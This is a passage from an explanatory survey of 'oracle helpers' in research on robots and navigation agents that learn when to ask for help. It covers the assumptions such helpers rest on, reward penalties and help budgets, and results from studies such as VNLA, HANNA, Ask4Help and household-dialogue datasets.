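# Oracle Helpers in Research on Robots That Ask for Help

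## What is an oracle helper, and why do robot researchers use one?

A robot that takes its tasks from people in ordinary language will sometimes get a request with more than one meaning. For example, a person might say "Place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic, and only the plastic one is safe to heat. If the robot guesses, it may wreck the microwave or start a fire, whereas asking which bowl to use would take a few seconds of the person's time. Research on robots that ask for help studies when a robot should stop and ask a person a question, and how much better it then does its task. In most of this research, the questions are answered by a program that has the right answer and always gives it, which researchers call an oracle.

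Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave a mobile robot arm in an office kitchen the microwave request and other ambiguous ones. A large language model proposed several next steps and scored them. When the robot always took the highest-scoring step, it chose an acceptable plan in 62% of tasks and finished 51%. When it could ask for help, it did so in 67% of tasks, chose an acceptable plan in 87% and finished 76%. A statistical method called conformal prediction determined when it should ask. The gap between acceptable plans and finished tasks stayed at 11 points, because asking can clarify which bowl to lift but doesn't improve the robot's grip. Ren and colleagues wrote the requests to be ambiguous, so asking would probably help less in an ordinary kitchen. They also assumed a human who "faithfully provides help".

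### Five assumptions in one word

An oracle helper is a simulated or scripted helper that has the correct answer and gives it whenever the robot asks. "Simulated user" is a broader term for any program that stands in for the person who gives the task or answers questions, such as a sentence template, a route planner or a language model. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a commercial language model plays the user in a robot simulation. It gives a vague instruction, follows the robot's progress and answers questions using a profile that specifies what the user wants. The profile is meant to keep the answers consistent, but the model can make mistakes, so a simulated user is not always a perfect oracle.

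The oracle rests on five assumptions, and each can fail without the others:

1. The helper has the answer. A house guest might not know which bowl is safe to heat.
2. It gives that answer correctly. People who know better still misspeak or press the wrong button.
3. It is always there.
4. Asking is free, or costs the same every time, whether the helper is idle or on the telephone.
5. Robot and helper understand question and answer as meant. "The one on the left" never turns out to be the robot's left.

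Few studies make all five assumptions in full. In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018), an agent looks for objects in a building and can call on an adviser who is "present at all times". Nguyen and colleagues gave the adviser perfect knowledge "for simplicity", but noted that it needs only some advantage over the agent, such as common sense or more experience of buildings. The fifth assumption holds for the agent's requests, which are simple signals with no content to misread, but not for the adviser's replies, which are in words that the agent has to learn to understand.

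Active learning, a neighbouring field, produced a similar list earlier. There, a program picks the examples it would learn most from and asks an oracle to label them. In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) objected to the assumption that this oracle is infallible, indefatigable, individual (there is only one) and insensitive to costs. Their list omits misunderstanding, perhaps because a label is harder to misunderstand than a spoken direction to a moving robot.

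### Simulators, teachers and penalties

Oracle helpers are easy to build because simulators already contain the answers. Nguyen and colleagues studied vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent finds its way through a building using images and language instructions. They used a simulator that turns scans of 90 real buildings into a graph of viewpoints less than five metres apart. The agent gets a camera picture and a request such as "Find a towel in the kitchen", but no map or position. The simulator has the full map, the agent's position and heading, and the location of every towel. Information that is available to the simulator but not to the robot is called privileged information.

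With that information, a planner computes the shortest path from the agent's viewpoint to the nearest goal. The adviser takes the next four moves along that path, and a template turns them into a phrase such as "turn 60 degrees left, go forward 2 steps". This advice is correct only in the sense that the path is the shortest in metres walked, and another path might take fewer actions.

The same planner can serve as a teacher. In imitation learning, the teacher provides the action it would take at each step, and training adjusts the agent's neural network to make that action more probable. The teacher is used only during training, while the adviser is also available during the test, when the agent must decide for itself when to ask for help. Nguyen and colleagues also used imitation learning to train the help-request policy, the part of the agent that makes this decision, with a second teacher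 that applies a few rules about when an agent is lost.

Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, supplies no model answers. The agent tries actions, collects rewards and drifts towards whatever earned more. In *Good Time to Ask* (2022), for instance, an agent in a household simulator learned in this way to ask "Is the target object in view?" An oracle creates an awkward problem here. If every answer is right and none costs anything, the best policy is to ask at every step. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual remedy, a penalty on each call:

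r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c, with c < 0 whenever the agent calls the expert.

Here r is the ordinary reward for action a in state s. The heavier the penalty, the less often the agent calls for help. Nguyen and colleagues instead used a help budget, which caps the number of requests in one task.

*PACT* (2026), on household robots that assist someone over many days, uses a more detailed reward. The robot earns 1 for acting alone and getting it right, and −1 for acting alone and getting it wrong. Asking earns 1 − λ if the robot needed to ask and −λ if it didn't, where λ is the penalty for asking. If p is the probability that the robot would be right without asking, acting alone earns 2p − 1 on average and asking earns 1 − p − λ, so asking is better when p is below (2 − λ)/3. At λ = 0.2, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 60% sure. The reward does not depend on the quality of the reply.

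### Where the word comes from

In robotics, the word "oracle" goes back at least to 2007, in work on planning theory. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under chance, the agent always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only observations that hint at its state, so it must act on its beliefs about which state it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, gives the usual account of the model.

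Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007), in *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied a special case of POMDPs in which the world gives no observations. At every step, the agent either acts or consults an oracle, which is available in any state and reveals the agent's exact state for a fixed cost. Bayer (1999), in *Approximation Algorithms for Solving Cost Observable Markov Decision Processes*, had already described agents that incur a cost to get information about their state. The oracle was attractive for mathematical reasons. General POMDPs are very hard to solve, and separating gathering information from acting let Armstrong-Crews and Veloso handle a problem with hundreds of thousands of action-states, far too large for an earlier approximate method.

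Their oracle "may be a human or a highly accurate sensor", and the mathematics is the same for both, but the difference matters for a robot in a corridor. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, pointed out that a robot can average out a noisy sensor by reading it repeatedly, while asking the same person twice does not give it a new observation. People in a building also sit in their own offices, may be busy, and are sometimes wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues went on to write a POMDP without the oracle.

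What oracles tell robots has changed since 2007. The first oracle told the robot where it was. The adviser in Nguyen and colleagues' work tells it what to do next, and the human in the kitchen experiment picks one option from a short list. By 2022, the survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation* treated "Oracle Guidance" as an ordinary category of task.

### The notation

Three of the symbols below describe the helper and come from Rosenthal and colleagues. The target failure rate, from Ren and colleagues, is how often the user will accept failure.

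| Symbol | Name | Meaning | With an oracle helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Availability | Probability that a helper answers at all when asked | 1 |
| η | Accuracy | Probability that an answer, once given, is correct | 1 |
| λ | Cost of asking | Penalty for taking up a helper's time, in units of task reward | 0 or a constant |
| h | Help rate | Share of steps or tasks in which the robot asks | Depends on the robot |
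| ε | Target failure rate | Failure rate the user tolerates; the promised success rate is 1 − ε | The user sets it |

Accuracy is measured only over the answers that arrive, so a request gets a correct answer with probability αη. Rosenthal and colleagues apply λ only when somebody replies, reasoning that an unanswered request bothered nobody. Ignorance and misunderstanding have no symbols of their own and appear, if at all, as a lower η, because a right answer that the robot misreads does the same damage as a wrong one. In the kitchen experiment, ε was 0.15, meaning a promised success rate of 85%, and 87% of the robot's plans succeeded.

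A single decision shows how the symbols work together. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, the robot would be right with probability p on its own, it follows any answer it gets, and it acts alone if none comes. Asking then improves its expected reward by

α(η − p − λ).

With an oracle, the gain from asking becomes 1 − p − λ. If waiting for a reply takes no time, the helper's availability scales the gain without changing its sign. The helper's accuracy, η, can make the gain negative, so the robot does better not to ask when η is below p + λ.

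### Why researchers use oracles

One reason is repeatability. A scripted helper always gives the same answer to the same question in the same state, so any difference between two help-request policies comes from the policies and not from a volunteer's mood. Nguyen and colleagues compared five ways of asking on thousands of test tasks, each with five random seeds, and reported success rates to within half a percentage point. Small lapses in repeatability cause trouble. Nguyen and Daumé III (2019) published a successor task in *Help, Anna!*, then found that their evaluation made the agent's behaviour vary between runs. They issued a second set of results and asked later researchers to compare against those.

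The number of answers needed matters even more. Nguyen and colleagues trained their agent for 100,000 iterations on batches of 100 tasks, or ten million episodes, in about 17 hours on one graphics processor. A volunteer who spent ten seconds on one answer per episode would need some 28,000 hours, or about fourteen years of full-time work. Even on small grid worlds, the penalty-trained agents in Singi and colleagues' comparison made thousands of expert calls during training, while the method they proposed makes none until the agent is deployed. Not every method needs an oracle, though. Ren and colleagues calibrated their planner on 400 examples, few enough for people to label, which took about an hour and a half in the single-step setting.

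Researchers can also use privileged information to determine what the best action would have been in many situations, as Nguyen and Daumé III note, and imitation learning requires this knowledge.

Finally, an oracle gives an upper bound. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a perfect adviser raised the agent's success from 6.4% to 34.5% in buildings it had never seen. An adviser who gave the same kind of directions but sometimes got them wrong should not do better with that agent. Researchers can therefore discard a help-request policy that gains nothing from an oracle before they recruit any participants. The bound applies only to that agent and that form of answer. A person who said "the towels are in the cupboard upstairs" might do better than the oracle, because a list of four moves cannot convey that information.

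### When the bound becomes a forecast

The 34.5% success rate with an oracle is not a reliable estimate of the rate with a human helper. If a robot would be right 62% of the time on its own, like the kitchen robot's planner, and the penalty for asking is 0.1, an oracle adds 0.28 to its expected reward. A helper who answers seven times in ten and is right in eight of ten answers adds about 0.06. If that helper is right in only seven of ten answers, asking lowers the expected reward. The helpers' figures are invented for illustration but plausible, and a published result with an oracle would not show which kind of helper a robot will have.

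Research on learning from human preferences has direct evidence of such a gap. In this research, a "teacher" compares two clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and a script often takes the teacher's place. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that some existing methods did better with scripted teachers than with real people on easy tasks, and warns that evaluation on scripts "can generate misleading information". But in a maze task, people gave the correct label because they noticed which direction the simulated ant was heading, which the script did not account for. A script is therefore an upper bound only where its criterion for the right answer is correct.

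Research on software agents has the same problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses an "Oracle User" with a fixed intent and nearly scripted replies. It calls for studies with real people before anyone concludes that asking the user caused the better results that accompanied it. Real people change their minds, tire of confirming things, and can be swayed by how an agent frames its request.

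Researchers can also use imperfect simulated helpers as a middle option between a perfect script and human volunteers. For *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers that were deliberately irrational in various ways, because they judged human input too expensive for routine evaluation and perfect simulated answers unrealistic. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) fitted their simulated operators to data from 27 participants, with separate models for novices and experts. They trained a help-request policy on simulated tunnel exploration, where an intervention could help or have no effect, before testing it with people supervising a physical robot.

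## How do navigation agents learn to ask a perfect adviser?

In 2018, Nguyen and colleagues gave an agent a perfect adviser in a task they named vision-based navigation with language-based assistance (VNLA). The agent has to learn both to find its way and to judge when it is lost. Later studies changed the adviser, the form of the advice or the penalty for asking.

### Deciding whether to ask

A person gives the agent a request such as "Find a cup in one of the bathrooms", without a route, because the person may not know the way either. The agent starts at a random viewpoint and succeeds if it stops within two metres of a viewpoint beside a bathroom cup. In one run that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the agent had been asked to find a towel in the kitchen and correctly ignored two towels in front of it in a bathroom.

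At each step the agent can turn left or right, tilt its camera up or down, go forward, or stop. A neural network reads the request and the camera picture and gives each of these six actions a tentative probability. A second, simpler network, the help-request policy, takes in these probabilities, the picture, the number of help requests left and the first network's internal state, then decides whether to ask for help.

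Next, the navigation network runs again. If the agent asked, the input now has the adviser's directions before the original request, as in "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left, find a cup in one of the bathrooms". If the agent did not ask, the input is unchanged. The agent acts on the probabilities from this second pass. Running the network twice lets the agent base its decision to ask on what it would have done without help.

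### Five rules for a teacher

For walking, the shortest path supplies the right action to imitate. For asking, there is no such easy source, because the best moment to ask depends on the agent's internal state and on a navigation policy that keeps changing during training. Computing that moment is expensive even with perfect information. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a teacher from rules of thumb. It asks for help when:

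- (a) the agent has strayed more than eight metres from the shortest path;
- (b) the agent is "confused", meaning that its tentative probabilities are spread too evenly;
- (c) the agent has stayed at the same viewpoint for nine steps;
- (d) the agent has at least as many requests left as steps;
- (e) the agent is at a goal, but its most probable action is to go forward.

Rule (b) compares the tentative probabilities p with complete indecision:

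log 6 − H(p) < 1.0

Here H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities, which grows as they become more even, and log 6 is the highest entropy possible with six actions. With natural logarithms, an agent that splits its probability evenly among three actions counts as confused, because the difference between log 6 and H(p) is 0.69, but an agent that splits it evenly between two does not, because the difference is 1.10.

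Rules (a) and (e) need privileged information, since the shortest path and the goal's location are available only from the simulator. The help-request policy still copies the teacher's decisions well. In buildings it had never seen, the agent succeeded in 34.5% of tasks with the learned policy and 35.0% when the teacher decided when to ask.

The two privileged rules contributed nothing to that figure. When Nguyen and colleagues trained agents on subsets of the rules, rules (b), (c) and (d) alone gave 35.5% in new buildings. Rules (a) and (e) alone gave 5.6%, slightly worse than never asking, and tightening rule (a) to four metres raised this only to 8.8%. They explain that late in training the agent has memorised its practice buildings and rarely strays, so it sees few examples of being lost and learns not to ask. They kept the two rules to show that a teacher can pass on knowledge the agent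 could not compute for itself, and they expected the rules to matter more in larger collections of buildings. An agent can check the other three rules itself at test time, without learning. In this study, privileged information was useful for answering the agent's requests but not for deciding when it should make them.

### Directions and takeovers

Each of the adviser's answers covers the next four actions. The adviser merges repeated actions, so two right turns become "turn 60 degrees right". Nguyen and colleagues did this to make the phrases harder to interpret.

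This kind of help is called an indirect intervention. The adviser adds information to the agent's surroundings, and the agent still chooses its own actions. In a direct intervention, the adviser's decisions replace the agent's. Taking hold of a self-driving car's steering wheel is a direct intervention, and telling the car to stop is an indirect one. A direct intervention always has the intended effect, whereas an indirect one can fail if the agent misreads it.

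Misreading also causes trouble in training. Suppose the directions are "turn left, go forward" and the agent turns right. The remaining directions no longer follow the shortest path, so the adviser and the walking teacher disagree. An agent that always obeyed the teacher might learn to ignore the adviser. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this conflict by letting the teacher act for the agent during the four steps after every request, so in training the agent only sees directions carried out correctly. They acknowledge that this creates a mismatch with the test, where the agent acts on its own reading and has had no practice recovering from a wrong one.

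To measure how much the directions helped, they trained three agents. The first had an adviser that took over without giving directions, the second had one that took over and also gave directions, and the third had the standard adviser, which only gave directions. In new buildings the agents succeeded in 32.2%, 34.6% and 34.5% of tasks, respectively. The third agent, which had to interpret the directions itself, did about as well as the second. This is unsurprising, because the phrases are close to a code for the actions and left little to misunderstand. Both agents that received directions needed more training than the one that did not.

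### What a help budget buys

Nguyen and colleagues set the help budget B for each task by a formula:

B = Tτ/k

T is the number of steps allowed for the task, τ is the share of those steps that the adviser's directions may cover, and k is again the number of actions in one answer. With T = 25, τ = 0.4 and k = 4, the budget is 2.5 requests, so the program rounds down to two and adds a third with probability 0.5. On average the directions cover 40% of the steps, which keeps comparisons fair between advisers who describe more or fewer actions per answer. With the same τ and k, a task of ten steps gets exactly one request.

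This budget lets the agent ask on only one step in ten, but the answers cover four steps in ten. The value of T also depends on the simulator. In a test, the length of the true shortest path would reveal how far away the goal is, so Nguyen and colleagues estimated T from training tasks that began and ended in the same types of room, and capped it at 25. A robot in a real house would have to identify the type of room it was starting from.

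They compared five ways of spending the budget:

| When the agent asks | Success in familiar buildings | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Continuously from the start, until the budget runs out | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| At random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| When the learned policy decides | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| When the rule-based teacher decides | 52.3% | 35.0% |

Asking at random captures about two thirds of the improvement in new buildings (18.7 of 28.1 points), so most of the benefit comes from having a perfect adviser at all, and good timing adds the rest. Asking continuously from the start probably does badly because the answers overlap. The answers to three requests on consecutive steps describe only six different actions, whereas the answers to three well-spaced requests describe twelve. The learned policy also makes more than half of its requests in the first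 fifth of the task, but it can space them out.

The adviser has, "for simplicity", perfect knowledge of the environment, the agent and the task. The next study in this line of research removed part of the adviser's knowledge of the environment.

### Helpers who stand in one place

In *Help, Anna!*, Nguyen and Daumé III introduced HANNA, a simulator that uses the same kind of scanned buildings as VNLA and gives the agent similar requests, such as "find a mug". But HANNA's helpers are scattered around the building, and each may know only part of it. The agent can ask for help only within a helper's "zone of attention", which extends two metres from where the helper stands.

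Each helper knows a few routes that start at its own position, and each route comes with an instruction that a person wrote. Nguyen and Daumé III took the instructions from Room-to-Room, a collection of 21,567 directions that researchers had crowdsourced for a different navigation task. One begins "Enter the bedroom and turn left immediately." An average building has 211 routes linking 125 locations, and giving every pair of locations its own instruction would take about 15,500. Nguyen and Daumé III prove that an agent that follows instructions perfectly could get between any two locations by chaining a few of them, and that the total number of instructions needed then grows only as N log N for N locations. Their construction needs at most about 1,700 for 125 locations.

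When the agent asks, the helper has to choose among its routes. For each route r it finds the point v that lies closest to any goal g, and it picks the route for which this distance is smallest:

r* = argmin over r of [ min over v in r and g of d(g, v) ]

Suppose one route ends six metres from the nearest mug, while another passes within three metres of a mug and then continues into the garden. The helper picks the second route. Because the written instruction describes the whole route, the helper adds a picture of the view at the point where the agent should leave it. When the agent leaves the route, it gets a second picture, showing the view at the goal nearest to that point.

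The way agents are taught when to ask also changed. In HANNA, the teacher waits until the episode is over and then reviews it. It marks a step as a moment for asking if the agent never got closer to its target afterwards, or if the agent was uncertain and its preferred move was wrong. In both cases, the agent must not have asked at that location before. Because the teacher can see where the agent ended up, it doesn't have to guess whether the agent was lost.

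In the first published results, the agent succeeded in 47% of tasks in buildings it had never seen, compared with 8% for an agent without help. In the second set of results, the agent's learned policy for when to ask succeeded in 45.4% of these tasks, with 4.4 requests per task. Asking at random succeeded in 36.0% with 6.6 requests, and asking after every five steps succeeded in 33.6% with 7.1. In familiar buildings, timing hardly affected success. The learned policy and asking after every five steps both succeeded in about 87% of tasks, though the learned policy made fewer requests.

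Misread advice, a problem that VNLA's phrases had almost removed, returned with human language. Nguyen and Daumé III also tested an agent that asked in the same way but carried out every instruction perfectly, using the simulator's shortest paths. It succeeded in 79.0% of tasks in new buildings. The real agent's success rate was almost 34 points lower because it misread advice, even though all the advice was good. In familiar buildings the gap was under four points. The instructions still helped, as an agent that got only the pictures succeeded in 29.9% of tasks in new buildings, 15 points fewer than the agent that got both.

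### Which assumptions HANNA dropped

| | VNLA (2018) | HANNA (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent can get help | Everywhere | Within two metres of a helper |
| Directions the helper can give | The next four moves from any place | A few routes from its own position |
| What the helper uses to choose its answer | Full map, agent's position, goal | Distance from each of its routes to the goal |
| Wording | Template | Written by people, with pictures |
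| Limit on asking | Help budget | None, but the results count the requests |
| Wrong or misleading answers | Never | Never |

HANNA drops templated language and partly relaxes the assumptions of constant presence and full knowledge. Availability, α, is still 1 inside the zones but is now 0 outside them. Helpers never leave their posts or refuse to help, and their availability doesn't depend on the time of day or how busy they are. *Good Time to Ask* later trained agents with a teacher who was present only some of the time.

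Nguyen and Daumé III describe the helpers as "not omniscient", which is true of the directions they can give. But to apply the selection rule, a helper must know how far every point on its routes is from the nearest mug, including mugs in rooms that none of its routes reach. A real person who knew only a few corridors could not make that choice or supply a photograph of a place beside the mug.

HANNA also assumes that help is always good. Nguyen and Daumé III guarantee that carrying out the instruction brings an agent closer to a goal. Accuracy, η, therefore stays at 1, and training in HANNA does not teach an agent to detect bad answers.

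### An expert who takes the controls

*Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) returned to direct intervention. When the agent asks for help, the helper, called the expert, chooses the next action instead of giving directions, and the agent carries it out. The agent is an existing model whose parameters stay fixed. A small help-request policy reads the agent's internal memory at every step and decides whether the agent or the expert chooses the next action. Developers can therefore add the ability to ask to a finished navigation model without retraining it.

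This policy learns when to ask through reinforcement learning, without a teacher to show it. The penalties are 10 for a failed task, 1 for the first request in a task, and 0.01 for each step the expert takes. The first request has a much larger penalty than later ones because interrupting a person is most of the trouble, and one more instruction adds little once that person is paying attention.

In a typical set of results, the expert took 17 steps per task, for a total penalty of 1.17. Ignoring the discount that reinforcement learning applies to later rewards, calling the expert is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 12 percentage points. A call is never worthwhile if the penalty for failure is only 1, but a gain of four points is enough if the penalty is 30. Singh and colleagues trained a single policy on failure penalties from 1 to 30 and gave it the current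 penalty as an input, so that a user can change how often the robot asks without retraining it.

They tested the method on two household tasks in simulation. In object search, the agent succeeded in 52% of tasks alone and in 86% with the expert taking 13% of the steps. In room rearrangement, where the agent has to put moved objects back where they belong, success rose from 7% to 90.4% with the expert taking 39% of the steps. The expert was again a program with privileged information. In object search, it computed the shortest path to the target.

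In rearrangement, the expert alone succeeded in 92.8% of tasks. The agent and expert together came close to that rate while the expert did two fifths of the work. This saves the expert a good deal of labour, but the agent contributes little skill, since it fails 93% of the time on its own. Singh and colleagues checked for this kind of dependence in object search by replacing the trained agent with one that moved at random. The help-request policy then gave the expert 99% of the steps.

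The timing of requests mattered more here than in VNLA. In object search, an agent that asked at random needed the expert for 41% of steps to exceed 90% success, while the learned policy exceeded 92% with the expert's help on 17% of steps. Singh and colleagues also compared their policy with a confusion rule from *Just Ask*, a 2020 navigation study that also simulated noisy answers. Under this rule, the agent asks when its two most probable actions are almost equally likely. With a fixed budget of 20 expert steps per task, the learned policy reached 70% success and the confusion rule 61%.

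### What happened with weaker experts

A real home will not have an expert that knows the shortest path to the target. Singh and colleagues acknowledged this and tested the policy, without retraining it, with other experts on 131 object-search tasks. Some were copies of the planner that replaced a fixed share of their actions with random ones. The others were 11 people from the researchers' organisation, who steered the agent from a keyboard.

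| Who takes over | Success | Steps taken by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55.7% | 0% |
| Planner | 87.7% | 11.1% |
| Planner, 10% random actions | 82.4% | 10.2% |
| Planner, 20% random actions | 84.0% | 11.8% |
| Planner, 40% random actions | 80.2% | 12.0% |
| Planner, 80% random actions | 61.8% | 19.9% |
| 11 people | 81.6% | 12.3% |

An expert that gave random actions four times in five still helped more than it hurt. The previous section's formula for a single decision implies that an agent that succeeds more than half the time alone should not consult such an expert. But that formula treats one answer as final. In object search, a wrong turn wastes a step or two, the agent can ask again, and the planner's next correct action takes the new position into account. Random errors also tend to cancel out over several steps. The random-action test did not include consistent errors, such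 as those of a person who wrongly believes that the keys are upstairs and sends the robot there every time. Rosenthal and colleagues made the same distinction when they separated people from noisy sensors.

The people did nearly as well as the planner. The six-point difference amounts to eight tasks out of 131 and is not much larger than the noise in the table, where a planner with 20% random actions beat one with 10%. Many of the failures happened because people misunderstood the rules and ended the task when they could see the object, while the simulator required the agent to be within one metre of it.

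The trial shows that the policy tolerates a helper whose individual moves differ from those in its training, as long as the helper is present and well informed. This doesn't establish that ordinary users could replace the oracle, because the participants saw both the agent's camera view and a view of the whole environment from above, which gave them some of the planner's privileged information. They were also colleagues who had agreed to sit at the keyboard and help with 10 to 15 tasks each.

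Singh and colleagues also point out that the underlying agent stays fixed, so it learns nothing from the expert's actions and may ask for help repeatedly in the same situation, which would annoy a real person.

### Handing control back

Once an agent can give up control, it also has to decide when to take it back. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Khanh Nguyen, who led the VNLA study, presents a benchmark for this problem. The benchmark has 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. In each one, a novice agent and an expert share one body, and a coordination policy decides at every step whose action to carry out.

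Danesh and colleagues' main change from *Ask4Help* is to remove the expert from training. The novice has mastered its training tasks and has never needed help. In the test, it faces harder or unfamiliar tasks and an expert it has never worked with. Each step the expert takes reduces the reward by a penalty, set as a fraction λ of the average reward per step. At λ = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert ends up with a reward of about zero. Since users will disagree about the right penalty, each policy's score combines its results over a range of values of λ.

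Without an expert, it is hard to tell which policy will ask at the right time, so Danesh and colleagues simulate the test. They train a weaker copy of the novice on only a few tasks, then have the copy act as the novice and the fully trained novice act as the expert. They use the coordination policy that does best in this simulated test for the real one. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best method was one that used the simulated test.

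In the comparison of 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, no method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with the frequency tuned in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. To find out how much room for improvement remained, Danesh and colleagues trained a reference policy with full access to the test tasks and the expert. They did not use people as the reference because people find it hard to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help. The reference policy's way of generating candidates produced substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the rule most existing methods use, which only compares a confidence score with a threshold, is too simple for the problem.

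Danesh and colleagues found that in 15 of the 19 environments, reference policies that could see the raw scene did better than those that relied only on the novice's internal signals. This finding is relevant to *Ask4Help*, whose policy sees only the agent's internal memory. An agent trained only to work alone may not store much usable information about its own uncertainty. The comparison is not exact, because *Ask4Help* used different tasks and a memory that builds up as the agent explores. Danesh and colleagues also warn that their simulated experts may not capture the variability and biases of human operators, and that real costs change with context while theirs are fixed.

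### Experts that are programs

In some recent work the expert is a program in deployment as well as in training, so it no longer stands in for a person. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) describes a robot whose general-purpose control model handles most of a task. Specialist controllers, each trained by reinforcement learning for one phase, can take over, hand back control and return later in the same task. To reduce needless switching, the method uses different conditions for taking over and handing back, an idea from the earlier LazyDAgger. These specialists don't tire or become unavailable, but they can still be wrong.

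Other work uses the expert only in training and aims to produce an agent that surpasses it. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) treats each expert as a black-box oracle, although the experts are ordinary hand-built controllers with modest tuning. Its stated aim is a learned policy that outperforms the controller it started from, and its experiments include deliberately weakened experts. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent learns when to hand over to an expert during training and is penalized for using it. The paper also tests whether an expert that often fails can still help a learner surpass it. In VNLA, the adviser's knowledge limited how well the agent could perform, but a learner that also collects its own rewards can surpass its expert.

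### Conversations with a guide

Navigation research has also moved towards helpers who must work something out before they answer. In *DialNav* (2025), a navigator moves through a building and decides when to ask a remote guide for directions. The guide has to infer the navigator's location from the navigator's description, whereas the adviser in VNLA and the helpers in HANNA already knew it. If the guide infers the wrong room, it can give directions that are correct from that room but wrong for the navigator.

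Agents can also now ask for more specific help. In VNLA and HANNA, the agent can only signal that it wants help. The agent in *Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), built around a multimodal model, writes its own questions. It can ask what an instruction means, which way to go, or for practical help with an obstacle. It stores the replies in a memory tied to places in the building and can reuse them in later tasks, which addresses Singh and colleagues' concern about repeated requests. On one navigation benchmark, a measure that combines success with the directness of the route rose from 82% to 93% when the agent returned to places it remembered, though the gain reflects everything it had stored, not only the replies.

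Sheng and colleagues' agent completed every task in four sets of 100, averaging 1.87 interactions per task. A perfect score on 100 tasks is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The score also reflects the combined performance of the agent and the guide who answers it, as the 34.5% in VNLA did. The guide's contribution is harder to judge here because a single reply can clear up an ambiguous instruction, point out a direction or get the agent past an obstacle.

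## How are answers scripted in household tasks, and what does the script leave out?

The agents in VNLA and HANNA asked for directions to an object, which a simulator can compute from its map. Household robots often need to ask what a person wants, which a map can't provide. If someone says "bring the cup" in a house with three cups, the researchers who built the simulation must decide which cup the person means before they can script an answer. Some datasets record conversations between two people. Others use templates to supply the answers or have a language model play the user.

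### Two people in conversation

*Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019) paired crowd-workers in a simulator of scanned houses to collect the Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation (CVDN) dataset. Both workers got a hint about an object in the goal room. The Navigator moved through the house and could stop at any time to type a question, and the Oracle typed the answers. According to *VISITRON* (2021), a later study on the same data, the Oracle could see the best next steps, computed by a shortest-path planner with full knowledge of the building. In CVDN, a person put these steps into words, whereas VNLA used a template.

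*Vision-Dialog Navigation by Exploring Cross-modal Memory* (2020) reports 2,050 conversations in 83 houses. Thomason and colleagues split these conversations into more than 7,000 tasks in which the agent reads the exchange so far and then tries to get closer to the goal. Agents did better when they could read more of the exchange. But the human Navigator has already asked the questions, so the agent never decides whether to ask, and nobody can answer it if it enters a room the Navigator did not visit.

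The recordings also give some evidence of how people use good advice. For each stretch of conversation, the dataset has the path the Navigator walked and the path the planner recommended. The two sometimes end in different places, which would never happen with a scripted helper and a scripted follower. Some Navigators may have misread the Oracle, and others may have kept exploring. Thomason and colleagues therefore offer a mixed training signal, which uses the human path when both paths end at the same point and the planner's path when they don't.

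*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) studies dialogue about household chores. A human Commander knows what the task requires, and a human Follower controls a body in a simulated home and carries out the task, asking questions along the way. The tasks range from making coffee to preparing breakfast, and details vary, such as whether a salad needs one slice of tomato or two. The dataset has over 3,000 sessions. Either person can send a message at any time, so questions and answers don't strictly alternate as they do in most simulated dialogues.

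The same data supports a challenge in which programs play both parts. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) describes an early attempt in which a simple Commander sent the text of the next subgoal and a learned Follower tried to carry it out, but the pair completed almost no tasks. The Commander had all the information, so most of the trouble must have been in turning words into actions over a long task (human Followers needed 131 actions on average). Padmakumar and colleagues left testing the trained programs with human partners for later work.

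### Answers from templates

ALFRED, an earlier collection of household tasks, gave the agent instructions but no way to ask questions. The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation* notes that DialFRED (2022) extended ALFRED to let the agent ask them. DialFRED generated the answers from templates. ELBA (2023), an agent for TEACh's chores, learns when to ask and which question to ask.

Templates limit what an agent can say, but researchers accept the limit because they have to check the questions automatically. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for restricting the questions in its task, Ask-to-Act. A user asks a simulated robot to "bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" without saying which of several cups they want. The cups may differ in colour, location, size or some combination of these. The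 robot has to explore the home, find the candidates and work out which one the user means.

It can ask only three kinds of question:

- Is it the red cup?
- Is it on the kitchen counter?
- Is it the large cup?

A language model always answers yes or no, using a text description of the home and the details of the target object, both of which are privileged information. Because the questions follow fixed patterns, Ramrakhya and colleagues could compute the answers before training and avoid running a second language model alongside the simulator for 50 million steps. The robot's physical skills are also scripted, and it chooses among 116 ready-made actions, such as picking up a named object.

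The robot's policy is a small multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text. It learns by reinforcement learning from this reward at each step:

r = 10 · (task done) + 2.5 · (subgoal reached) + r₃ · (useful question) − 0.05 · (question over budget) − 0.01

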